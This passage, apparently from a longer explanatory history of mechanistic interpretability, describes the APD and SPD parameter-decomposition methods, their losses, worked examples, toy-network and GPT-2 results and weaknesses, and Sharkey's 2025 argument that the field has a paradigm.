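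## Attribution-based parameter decomposition, January 2025

Apollo Research published its method for decomposing weights later the same month. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, named it attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD, and tried it on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew in advance. (The other authors were Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey.)

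APD treats all of a network's weights as one vector, θ*, and writes it as a sum of C components, P₁ to P_C, each the same length as θ*. A component can therefore include weights from several neurons, attention heads or layers. For example, if a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, Braun and colleagues expect one component to contain all the weights responsible, even if they are spread over several layers. Ablating that component should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

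Attribution-based parameter decomposition has three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network must need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each must be simple (simplicity). Faithfulness here means only that the sum is right. All three requirements are necessary. Without simplicity, a single component equal to the whole network would satisfy the other two. Without minimality, a list of the network's neurons would be enough. Without faithfulness, the method could produce components that imitate the network's behaviour but don't occur in its weights.

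### Scoring components on an input

The first loss term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components:

```
L_faithfulness = Σ (θ* − P₁ − P₂ − … − P_C)²     over every weight
```

For minimality, the method has to determine which components the network needs on a given input. Braun and colleagues count components as inactive only if the output stays the same when any combination of them is partly or wholly ablated. Ablating them all at once is not a sufficient test. Suppose a network has a single weight and computes 2x, and a decomposition splits the weight into 2, 5 and −5. The 5 and −5 have nothing to do with the network, but they cancel, so ablating both leaves the output unchanged. Ablating only the −5 changes the output to 7x.

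Testing every combination would take far too many runs of the network, so APD estimates the effect of each component from gradients, taken here with respect to the weights. Multiplying each weight's gradient by the amount of that weight that the component supplies, and adding up over all the weights, gives a rough estimate of what ablating the component would do to that output. The component's attribution on input x combines these estimates over all d outputs:

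```
A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_w  ∂f_o(x)/∂θ_w × P_c,w )² )
```

Here o runs over the outputs and w over the weights. In the one-weight example, the components 5 and −5 each have an attribution of 5|x|, compared with 2|x| for the genuine component, so neither would count as inactive.

The method then adds up the k components with the highest attributions, runs the network a second time with only those, and compares the outputs:

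```
κ(x)          =  sum of the k components with the highest A_c(x)
L_minimality  =  D( f(x; θ*), f(x; κ(x)) )
```

D is a measure of distance, such as squared error. Training on this loss helps the selected components better account for the input, which should raise their attributions on similar inputs. In practice, k is the average number of components per input, because the method picks the highest attributions across a batch so that a complicated input can use more components than a simple one.

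Different computations can give the same output, so matching outputs may not be enough. In two of the three experiments, the authors also trained the second run to reproduce some of the network's hidden activations. They could not say in general which activations should match, because inactive components are expected to add some noise that the next nonlinearity removes.

### The penalty on rank

A component counts as simple if its matrices have low rank, meaning that each is a sum of few rank-one pieces. Rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so APD penalises singular values instead. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose rows are at right angles to one another and whose columns are too, and the singular values are the sizes of those pieces. The matrix that earlier split into A and B has singular values 3 and 1, the sizes of A and B. The penalty applies only to the components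 selected on the current input:

```
L_simplicity = Σ over selected c  Σ over matrices l  Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|^p      with p at most 1
total loss   = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity
```

The λs are the singular values, and α and β weight the two terms. Because p is at most 1, the penalty is smaller for one large singular value than for several small ones with the same sum of squares. At p = 1, for example, the penalty is 1 for singular values of 1 and 0, but 1.41 for 0.71 and 0.71. Recomputing the singular values at every step would be slow, so the method stores each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and penalises the sizes of those pieces.

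### How the losses approximate a shortest description

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from description length. Besides naming the components in use on an input, the message gives the attribution of each, with one number for each rank. If a number takes α bits, the length is:

```
bits for input x = Σ over components in use ( log₂ C + α × total rank )
```

The first part of the description grows with the number of components in use, and the second with their total rank. Neither count has a usable gradient, so the training losses are proxies. Choosing k sets the average number of components in use, and the minimality loss then reduces the error at that number. The faithfulness loss penalises differences between the sum of the components and the network's actual weights.

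The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should merge. With 1,024 components and α = 8, each piece takes 18 bits to describe on an input that uses it, so two separate pieces take 36. A merged component takes 26 bits whether the input uses one piece or both. Merging shortens the average description if more than four ninths of the inputs that use either piece use both. A larger α keeps more pieces separate, and at α = 0 everything merges back into the original network.

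The number of parts depends on a setting the researcher chooses, as it does with sparse dictionaries. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan pointed out that description length was supposed to provide a principled way to make such choices. Sharkey answered that one has to fix some quantities, such as the permitted error, and that he expected a range of best trade-offs and perhaps no single optimum.

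The derivation has another gap. A commenter on Apollo Research's post about the method asked why a rank-two component should need two numbers when APD uses only one attribution to decide whether to select it. One of the authors replied that the message is meant to describe each rank-one piece separately, but conceded that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why the recipient would want that. Description length therefore doesn't fully justify the rank penalty, though the penalty may still be a sensible measure of simplicity.

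### Why extra components should not cause splitting

Braun and colleagues argue that APD can't split features as a growing sparse dictionary does, because its components have to add up to the weights. For example, suppose a layer applies a matrix to two activations with no ReLU afterwards, and its inputs lie along the three evenly spaced directions from the superposition example. A transcoder can have a separate entry for each direction, because the ReLU in its encoder switches an entry off for the other two. An APD component is only a matrix, so if it has no effect on the second and third directions, it can't affect the first either, because the first is minus the sum of the other two. Adding more components therefore can't split the layer into three components that each act on only one direction.

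The argument assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in its weights. This is true of theoretical constructions for computing in superposition, but Braun and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether it is true of trained networks.

### One training step

Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition compresses sparse features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the same matrix W does both jobs. With three features, two dimensions, b = 0 and the evenly spaced directions as columns:

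```
W = | 1  -0.5   -0.5  |
    | 0   0.87  -0.87 |
```

When only the first feature is present, the network needs only the first column, because the ReLU removes the interference from the others. The natural mechanisms are therefore three matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that APD has nearly found them, but that part of the first column is still in the second component:

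```
P₁ = | 0.8  0  0 |    P₂ = | 0.2  -0.5   0 |    P₃ = | 0  0  -0.5  |
     | 0    0  0 |         | 0     0.87  0 |         | 0  0  -0.87 |
```

These add up to W, so the faithfulness loss is zero. On the input (1, 0, 0), the network outputs (1, 0, 0). The second and third outputs are on the flat part of the ReLU, so their gradients are zero. The first output is the squared length of W's first column, so its gradient is 2 for the top-left weight and zero for every other weight. The attributions are 0.92 for P₁, 0.23 for P₂ and 0 for P₃. With k = 1, the method selects P₁.

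Running the network on P₁ alone gives 0.8² = 0.64 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.13. The gradient of this error with respect to the 0.8 entry is −1.15, so reducing the error requires increasing the entry. The simplicity penalty, with p = 1 and α = 0.1, adds 0.1 to the gradient, bringing it to −1.05. A gradient descent step of size 0.05 then raises the entry from 0.8 to about 0.85.

The first column now adds up to 1.05, so the faithfulness loss reduces both the 0.85 and the stray 0.2. On later inputs with the first feature, the minimality loss keeps raising P₁ again but doesn't affect P₂, which isn't selected. When the second feature appears and the method selects P₂, the stray entry makes P₂'s rank two and raises its penalty from 1.00 to 1.18. Over many steps the 0.2 shrinks towards zero and P₁ approaches the full column.

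### Results on the toy model of superposition

Braun and colleagues ran APD on two sizes of this model and on two other toy networks:

| Toy network | Size | Expected mechanisms | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, small | 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 columns of W | Cosine similarity 0.998, length ratio 0.893 |
| Superposition, larger | 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 columns of W | Cosine similarity 0.996, length ratio 0.935 |
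| Compressed computation | 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | 100, one per function | Mostly one component per function, with some overlap |
| Cross-layer computation | 100 functions, 25 neurons in each of two layers | 100, one per function | Similar, with more overlap |

The cosine similarities show that for every column of W, some component has a column pointing in almost exactly the same direction. The length ratios show that those columns were 7 to 11% too short. But both measures are calculated from one column of a component at a time, so a single component equal to W would score a perfect 1 on each. The plot of the small network's components is better evidence that the columns were separated, because each component contains one column and almost nothing else. Singular value decomposition could not have found these five components, since it splits a matrix of rank two into at most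 two pieces.

The missing length resembles a known fault of sparse autoencoders, whose sparsity penalty makes feature strengths too small. Braun and colleagues suspect that APD has a similar trade-off between the rank penalty and reconstructing the output. The components still add up to W, so whatever is missing from one component must be in others.

### Compressed computation

The first experiment had mainly tested storage, and the second was meant to test computation. The network receives 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each of which is zero 99% of the time, and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each one. The inputs travel along 100 fixed random directions in a stream of 1,000 activations, which passes straight through to the output. A layer of 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its results to it. The stream already supplies xᵢ, so the 50 neurons seem to have to compute 100 ReLU functions.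 The trained network treated all 100 inputs much alike, using a mixture of neurons for each, and did better than it would have by computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest.

APD started with 130 components, because some become inactive on all inputs during training. It found components that each computed the function for one input, using largely the same neurons as the original network. Ablating a random half of the components changed the output little if the ones responsible for the current inputs were spared, but the error rose sharply when those were ablated as well.

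The separation was imperfect and hard to improve by changing k. On average, one input is nonzero at a time. With k = 1.28, the method usually had more components available than it needed, and it spread the computation for some inputs over several components. With k = 1, this happened less, but more components handled two inputs each. In the two-layer network, restricting each component to rank one in each matrix mostly fixed both problems.

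The network itself was a questionable test. Braun and colleagues chose the cautious name *compressed computation* because they weren't sure that the network computes in superposition, which would mean sharing neurons between functions that are rarely needed together. In June 2025, Bhagat and colleagues, supervised by Heimersheim, concluded in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that it probably doesn't.

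Bhagat and colleagues traced the network's advantage to the stream. Its random directions aren't quite perpendicular, so the inputs interfere slightly with one another. The neurons therefore also have to correct this mixing, yet the network's advantage grew as Bhagat and colleagues increased the mixing and disappeared when they removed it. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it, its error immediately rose to at least the level of a network that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest. They did not fully work out what the original network does.

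This greatly reduces the experiment's value. The ablation results still hold, because they compare the components with the network, not with the task. APD also divided this network into parts that mostly specialise in one input each. But the 100 expected mechanisms came from the task, on the assumption that the network computes 100 ReLU functions. If the network mainly exploits the mixing, the right decomposition is unknown, and agreement with the expected one is weaker evidence than it seemed. The experiment can't establish that APD separates computations in superposition. A fairer test is possible, because removing the stream and penalising the fourth power of the error instead of its square produces a network that shares 50 neurons among 100 functions.

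### Computations spread across two layers

The third experiment kept the task and the residual stream but put 25 neurons in each of two layers. A transcoder trained on one layer would capture only part of each computation. APD, starting with 200 components, found single components that used the relevant neurons in both layers, though more components than before handled two inputs. Because the network has the same mixing, the same doubt applies to its expected mechanisms. The experiment still shows that one component can gather weights from different layers.

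Braun and colleagues also built a two-layer network by hand, so that they could be certain of its mechanisms. Each of its four switches turns on a different wavy function, which ten neurons approximate. APD recovered the four functions roughly, but it did worse on this network than on the others in the paper. Some weights ended up in the wrong component, others appeared where the network has none, and small changes in the settings made training fail. Braun and colleagues describe the published decomposition as a cherry-picked run.

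Filan's broader worry was that a method that found only features could pass the same tests as APD, because the expected mechanisms in the three trained networks correspond one to one with features of the input. Sharkey agreed. He suggested adding a rotation to the middle of the superposition model, between compression and reconstruction. Every input needs the whole rotation, so APD should find one component for each feature plus a separate one for the rotation, which corresponds to no feature. He thought the team had probably tried this but could not remember a result. The first evidence for parameter decomposition therefore came from cases where the two approaches should give similar answers.

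### Costs and faults

Each APD component has as many weights as the whole network, so splitting a network with 100 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing a trillion numbers. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, memory grows with the square of the network's size. Computing the attributions also takes a separate backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) for every output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs. Braun and colleagues replied that training dictionaries for every layer and then tracing the connections between them might take even more computing resources. That may be true, but researchers had already trained dictionaries on large language models, while nobody could run APD on one.

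The second fault is sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. Results depended heavily on the weights of the loss terms, somewhat less on k, and little on the learning rate and batch size. The method worked on the smallest superposition model only after the authors changed where the attributions came from, which didn't help elsewhere. Sharkey told Filan that they chose k by searching for values that produced the known mechanisms. That is acceptable when testing whether a method can work at all, but it can't be done with a real network, whose mechanisms aren't known in advance.

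Gradients are also an unreliable guide to the effect of ablation, because they measure the effect of a small change and ablation is a large one. The standard example is an attention head with two positions whose scores differ by 10. The higher-scoring position gets 99.995% of the attention. The gradient there is so close to zero that it predicts a drop of about 0.05 percentage points if the difference disappears, but the attention would actually fall to 50%. APD could therefore miss a component because the network relies on it so heavily.

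How much this contributed to the early failures is uncertain. Sharkey blamed gradients for the trouble with the hand-built network. But one author commented under Apollo Research's post that they had tried ablating components one at a time instead, mostly on that network, and noticed little difference. Another commenter said the two measures had agreed closely in his experience. Saturated attention is a good reason to expect problems in language models, but it can't explain failures in toy networks without attention.

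### What the authors were prepared to replace

Filan asked Sharkey which parts of the method were essential. Sharkey said he wasn't attached to gradient attributions at all and would accept any good measure of a component's causal effect. He also wanted to stop choosing k by hand. He was open to changing the definition of simplicity, partly because it adds up rank layer by layer and so penalises a mechanism for spreading over two layers when it could fit into one. He regarded decomposing the parameters into directions in parameter space as fundamental. He hoped APD would be the first of a family of methods whose components add up to the original weights, though he acknowledged there might be other ways to decompose a network.

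This is close to declaring a hard core and a protective belt in advance. Sharkey would count replacing the gradients as a repair, but giving up on decomposing the weights as abandoning the programme. Filan raised the case of networks trained on modular addition or similar mathematical tasks, in which every mechanism may be active on every input. Sharkey accepted that APD might then return the original network. That could well be the right answer, but it also protects the core, because a failure to find parts doesn't count against the programme unless someone knows independently that the parts exist.

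Apollo Research was already considering replacing the gradient attributions with a trained mask for each component, a number that sets how much of the component to keep on each input. It was also considering breaking the network into rank-one pieces first and grouping them into larger components afterwards, which would save memory and seemed to make training more stable. The next version of the method, in June 2025, used trained masks and rank-one pieces.

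## Stochastic parameter decomposition, June to November 2025

Three of the people who developed APD, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, where they published its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The paper kept APD's aim but changed most of its method. It replaced full-size components with rank-one components, gradient attributions with a trained estimate of how far each component can be ablated, and selection of the k highest-scoring components with random partial ablation.

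### Rank-one subcomponents

Every APD component was as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, or SPD, writes each weight matrix separately as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, each of which is a column U times a row V:

```
W ≈ U₁V₁ + U₂V₂ + … + U_C V_C          for each matrix W in the network
```

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an APD component stores a million numbers and a subcomponent stores 2,000. Ten thousand subcomponents take 20 million numbers, compared with 10 billion for the same number of APD components. The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the number of rows or columns, so the method can still look for computations in superposition.

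Stochastic parameter decomposition keeps the faithfulness loss but drops the simplicity loss, because a rank-one piece of a single matrix is already as simple as APD's penalty could make it. The drawback is that a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers is now split into pieces that someone has to put back together.

### Causal importance and random masks

APD's gradients could be close to zero for a part that the network relies on heavily. Bushnaq and colleagues start instead from a definition of what it means for a network to need a subcomponent. Its causal importance on an input, g, is a number from 0 to 1. The output has to stay the same when every subcomponent is multiplied by a mask anywhere between its own g and 1, in any combination. The mask is:

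```
m = g + (1 − g) × r          with r between 0 and 1
```

With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the network runs with that subcomponent scaled to 60%.

| Causal importance | Mask at r = 0 | Mask at r = 0.5 | Mask at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A component with an importance of 1 is never ablated, because its mask is 1 whatever r is. If the importance is 0, the component can be ablated anywhere from not at all to completely.

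There are infinitely many combinations of masks, so SPD samples them. For each input in a training step, it draws a new r uniformly between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent, runs the network with the masked weights and compares the output with the original. The network from the last section computes 2x, and its one weight is split into 2, 5 and −5. If their importances are 1, 0 and 0, and the draws for the 5 and the −5 are 0.9 and 0.3, the masked network computes 2x + 4.5x − 1.5x = 5x. Training can avoid such errors by raising the importance of the 5 and the −5, which the loss penalises, or by shrinking both to zero, which carries no penalty because the three pieces still add up to 2.

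Measuring g directly would also take far too many runs, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict it. In the toy experiments, this network receives one number, the amount of the subcomponent's input direction (its row V) that the activations contain. It passes that number through a single hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey described the network as a slightly fancy threshold. When an ablation damages the output, the gradient passes back through the mask m to g and trains the network to raise it. A saturated attention head looks unimportant when judged by gradients, but SPD should give it a high importance because removing it altogether changes the output.

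The importance function g, like the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, determines which parts count as active. But an encoder's values also go into the reconstruction as feature strengths, so a sufficiently powerful encoder could do computation that would be mistaken for the network's. In SPD, g only sets the lower limit of a random mask. Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD should in theory work with any method of predicting importance, however complex. The importance functions can also be thrown away after training, as Sharkey pointed out, because the unmasked subcomponents still add up to the original network.

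### The losses

The full loss has four terms:

```
L_reconstruction  =  D( f(x; masked weights), f(x; W) )       averaged over S random draws
L_layerwise       =  the same, but masking one matrix at a time, averaged over the matrices
L_importance      =  Σ g^p                                    over every subcomponent
total loss        =  L_faithfulness + β₁ L_reconstruction + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance
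```

D again measures the distance between two outputs. Masking every subcomponent at once makes the first term noisy, and the layerwise term gives a steadier signal. One draw per step (S = 1) was enough in practice, but the layerwise term needs an extra run of the network for every matrix, which takes a lot of compute in a deep model. Without the importance term, setting every importance to 1 would be a perfect solution.

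SPD mostly avoids APD's shrinkage because its penalty on importance, unlike APD's penalty, doesn't act on the weights themselves. Suppose a network computes 2x with one weight, and a single subcomponent holds the whole weight. If its importance is g, the squared error averaged over the random draws is (4/3)(1 − g)²x². With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0, β₃ = 0.003 and p = 1, the loss is lowest at g = 0.999 when x = 1 and at g = 0.55 when x = 0.05. The penalty pushes the importance below 1, slightly for the large input and a lot for the small one.

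A sparse autoencoder that penalised the squares of its entries could halve the penalty by replacing one entry of strength 1 with two of strength 0.5. In stochastic parameter decomposition, splitting a necessary subcomponent in two instead doubles the penalty for any p, because each half has an importance of about 1. This let Bushnaq and colleagues use p = 2 in most of their experiments.

### How closely SPD recovered known mechanisms

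Bushnaq and colleagues reran the trained toy networks from the APD paper and added harder ones:

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | Cosine similarity 0.998, length ratio 0.893 | 1.000 and 0.993 |
| Superposition, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 and 0.935 | 1.000 and 1.010 |
| The smaller one with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | 1.000 and 0.992, plus 2 subcomponents for the identity |
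| The larger one with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | 1.000 and 1.031, plus 10 subcomponents for the identity |
| Compressed computation, one layer | Mostly one component per function, with some overlap | One subcomponent per function in the input matrix |
| The same task over two layers | Similar, with more overlap | One component per function, spread over both layers |
| The same task over three layers | Too sensitive to its settings to work | One component per function, spread over all three layers |

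In the first two networks, the columns were now within about 1% of the right length. The cosine similarities are also better evidence than they were for APD, because a rank-one matrix has only one column direction, so no single subcomponent can match five columns that point in different directions. In the smallest network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents, and the 15 extra ones shrank to almost nothing.

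Most of the table compares two versions of parameter decomposition, which is the easy kind of comparison on Lakatos's account. The networks with an identity matrix bear more directly on the rivalry with sparse dictionaries. They add a layer to the superposition model, between compression and reconstruction, that passes activations on unchanged. This is close to the rotation test that Sharkey had suggested to Filan. In the smaller network, all five features go through the same two-by-two matrix, so the correct decomposition of that matrix has two subcomponents, both active on every input, whereas a method that only listed features would find five.

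Random masks rule out a failure that Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had asked about, in which the parts drift into a different algorithm while some part that never runs makes up the difference in the weights. Sharkey thought this was a reasonable worry about APD. For example, in the three-feature model with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), a decomposition could give the identity matrix one part per feature, which reads that feature's direction and writes it back. When only the first feature is present, its part alone gives the correct output, (1, 0), so the decomposition uses one active part instead of two. The three parts add up to 1.5 times the identity, so the decomposition also needs a filler equal to −0.5 times the identity, which it treats as inactive on every input. A method that runs only the selected parts could miss this. SPD turns every inactive part on by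 a random amount. If the second feature's part gets a mask of 0.8 while the third part and the filler get 0, the layer outputs (1.2, −0.35), and the network gives the first feature a strength of 1.2 instead of 1.

The result supports the argument that feature splitting is prevented by requiring subcomponents to sum to the original weights, since SPD had 20 subcomponents available for that matrix and used two. Bushnaq and colleagues argued that a transcoder would keep splitting such a layer as its dictionary grew, but they did not train one to test this. From the same argument about splitting, Sharkey predicted on The Cognitive Revolution that a language model would need fewer subcomponents than dictionary entries, though he called this an open empirical question.

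### The two methods disagree about one matrix

The compressed-computation network has an input matrix that feeds its 50 neurons and an output matrix that adds their results back to the stream of activations. APD and SPD both split the input matrix by function. APD also split the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function, and Braun and colleagues had presented this split as correct. SPD split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents, many of which were active regardless of which input was present. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that these subcomponents form one component of rank 50, and that APD had split the output matrix incorrectly because k was badly chosen.

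They may be right. SPD reproduced each neuron's contribution more closely than APD, and its parts didn't respond weakly to a second function as some of APD's had. But they didn't know beforehand which answer to expect for this matrix, so the result doesn't count as recovering a known mechanism. The answer also depends on β₃. When they set it too high, the output matrix again split into roughly one subcomponent per function. They rejected that setting because reconstruction got worse and the importances of needed subcomponents fell far below 1. Those reasons are sensible and don't depend on knowing the answer, but they still require a judgement about how much error is too much.

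The input matrix was a fairly easy case. Its 100 input directions lie in a stream of 1,000 activations, so 100 rank-one pieces can read them all without interference. In the one-layer network, SPD also started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix and couldn't have found more. The two-layer result is more convincing, because SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix and still split the input matrices into one component per function. The doubt about what these networks compute applies to SPD as much as it did to APD. Results for two and three layers also varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the recovered contributions were systematically a little too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not know why.

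### Sensitivity to settings

Bushnaq and colleagues give several reasons why SPD should be easier to train. It doesn't require guessing k. With top-k selection, a tiny change in the weights can swap one active component for another and abruptly change the function being trained, while unselected components get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can't correct them. Random masks leave nearly every subcomponent at least partly on, so almost all of them get gradients. SPD also drops the simplicity loss, which conflicted with faithfulness.

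The team report less tuning but did not measure how wide a range of settings works, so it is hard to say how far the sensitivity fell. The values of β₃ in their experiments range from 0.000005 to 0.003, a factor of 600, although part of that reflects different values of p and different tasks. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, which announced the paper, acknowledges that SPD still has "non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings. Sharkey says the settings still matter but now have predictable effects, so a researcher can tell which one to change.

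That helps only if researchers can recognise a good result in a network whose mechanisms nobody knows. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it as a single component. They also suggest testing SPD on the model's embedding matrix, where the mechanisms are usually known in advance, with one for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. They did not run either check in their experiments.

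### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis, an older method, studies what happens between a cause and its effect. In a neural network, a researcher changes an intermediate part, such as a neuron or an attention head, and measures how much of the input's influence on the output passes through it. Researchers usually have to choose these parts, called mediators, in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues describe SPD as a search for good mediators, because it learns which parts to intervene on while learning how far each can be ablated. It also intervenes on weights, whereas much of the earlier work intervened on activations.

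A part can have a causal importance above 0 even if ablating it alone would not change the output. Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough. If both had an importance of 0, random masks would sometimes remove most of both and change the output, so training has to give at least one copy a higher importance. This matters in practice because researchers have found this kind of self-repair in language models, where later parts compensate for a missing one.

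### A two-step circuit in a small transformer

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, two independent researchers, Christensen and Smith (2025), applied the method to transformers, the architecture of language models. The original importance function uses only one position in the text at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it could give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second is likely to matter more for "manager". They therefore first added a small attention layer before each set of importance functions so that the rest of the text could affect the estimate. This slowed training from nine steps a second to six on sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments).

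The first network had two attention layers with one head each and only 16 activations per position. It read 64 tokens in which a marker appeared twice, once at a random place and once at the end, and had to output the token that followed the first marker. The solution, which researchers call an induction head, takes two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to the marker, which adds to that token's activations the information that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity.

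Each attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which together control where each position attends, and a value matrix, which controls what information it receives. SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each of the model's six such matrices. It used one in each of five matrices and 11 in the second layer's value matrix, where about five were active at a time. Christensen and Smith attribute the exception to the need to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction. The subcomponents were mostly active where the two-step account predicts. For instance, the second layer's key subcomponent was active only on the token after the first marker. SPD also needed fewer rank-one pieces to match the model's output than a baseline that repeatedly removed the smallest pieces of a singular value decomposition.

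Ablating every subcomponent as far as its importance allowed barely changed the network's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was 0.0001. The attention patterns matched less well, with a divergence from the original of 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. Christensen and Smith do not explain the gap. They trained the decomposition only on the final prediction, so the first layer's attention may differ only at positions that don't affect that prediction. If so, the difference is harmless, but the close match in predictions can't establish that.

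### Two sentences in GPT-2 Small

Christensen and Smith decomposed a real language model, GPT-2 Small, on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Most of the model is unnecessary for two predictions, so the decomposition could contain a new shortcut in the last layer that wrote "golf" directly, with the difference hidden in weights that neither sentence needed. They often saw signs of this despite using random masks, so they added losses that replaced only a random subset of the model's layers with masked versions at a time. This was meant to stop a shortcut from depending on the rest of the decomposition being in place.

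The result had 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. They did not compare this figure with results from pruning methods, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still runs and spreads its attention evenly. In the first layer's MLP (the part of a transformer layer that isn't attention), two subcomponents were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods".

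Christensen and Smith then removed these directions from the original model's weights. This sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for the targeted athlete and left other examples, including a set of 100 synthetic facts, largely unaffected. For Bryant, they had to remove one direction for the first name and another for the surname to get the full effect. The edit did not block recall from sport to athlete, since the model still named Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

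They suggest that they may have found where the model stores these facts, earlier in the network than previous work placed them. Their own checks make this less certain. Causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores activations one place at a time, suggested that the Bryant and Woods facts could be edited anywhere from the first to the sixth MLP. In the Bryant example, the model could do without the whole layer where editing worked best, so a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored. The same check can't show whether the facts are stored in the first layer, because deleting that layer breaks the model.

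The experiment shows that SPD can find narrow, editable directions in a language model that was not built as a test case, but it does not establish what a decomposition trained on ordinary text would look like. Christensen and Smith did not run a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder on the same sentences, so the experiment provides no evidence that SPD finds better directions than rival methods.

### Grouping and harmful combinations

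None of this work tested a general way of grouping subcomponents into whole components. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped theirs by inspection, which was possible because they knew what each toy network had learned or could see 50 subcomponents becoming active together. Labenz asked how anyone could tell that these 50 formed a single part. Sharkey answered that a researcher can choose how finely to decompose a network, and that none of the resulting decompositions is uniquely correct. Sharkey's answer describes the trade-off fairly but doesn't provide a procedure for grouping subcomponents. An explicit clustering method came only with the next version in 2026.

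The second gap is that training tests only random masks, while the definition requires unimportant subcomponents to be harmless in every combination. Suppose that 200 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1 when fully on, half of them upwards and half downwards. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel and the typical error is about 0.4. Turning on only the hundred that push upwards shifts the output by 10. A random draw will practically never produce that combination, so it would barely affect the training loss. The 2026 method searches for such combinations.

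## The 2025 dispute over whether this is a separate programme

Shortly before stochastic parameter decomposition came out, Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that decomposing weights might open a new phase for mechanistic interpretability ("mech interp") as a whole. People often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has not yet settled on a shared framework in Thomas Kuhn's sense. Sharkey thought it had always had one, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units.

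The inheritance includes the idea that a network represents things and can spread each representation over many neurons. It also includes methods, such as disabling parts of a system to see what stops working. Neuroscientists damage or cool parts of a brain, and interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network. Researchers in both fields have welcomed the discovery of single neurons that respond to one famous person, such as Jennifer Aniston in the brain and Donald Trump in an image classifier. Sharkey himself called the argument "handwavy" and accepted that someone who sees interpretability as part of machine learning could reasonably disagree.

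### Two waves and a possible third

Within this framework, Sharkey distinguishes two smaller paradigms, which he calls waves. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Some researchers doubted that neural networks contained any structure worth studying, so finding and documenting it was a contribution in itself. By the end of this wave, researchers described features as the fundamental units of networks, and circuits as features connected by weights. Polysemantic neurons did not fit this picture. The second wave began in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in toy models. Sparse dictionaries soon offered a way to separate the overlapping features.

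By mid-2025 Sharkey thought that an accumulation of unsolved problems had put the second wave in crisis, and that a disappointing result at Google DeepMind had been the last straw. elsiejang1, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, describes the experiment in a retelling of Sharkey's essay. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues reported that features from sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and their team gave such research a lower priority. Most of the other problems on Sharkey's list were conceptual, and he explained how parameter decomposition might solve them:

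| Problem in the second wave | Proposed solution |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature | A feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism |
| Some features take up several dimensions, and it is unclear where one ends and another begins | They come from mechanisms with several dimensions, and the shortest description of the network fixes the boundaries |
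| Features have geometric arrangements that the theory does not explain | Later mechanisms act on that part of activation space and need the arrangement |
| Features split and absorb one another | Components have to add up to the weights, which limits how finely they can divide |
| Representations can spread over several layers or attention heads | One component can contain weights from all of them |

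Days of the week are the standard example of the third problem. elsiejang1 explains that language models arrange them in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Superposition can explain why the directions for different days overlap, but not why they form a circle. On Sharkey's account, they would form a circle because some mechanism performs cyclic computations on them, such as counting forward three days.

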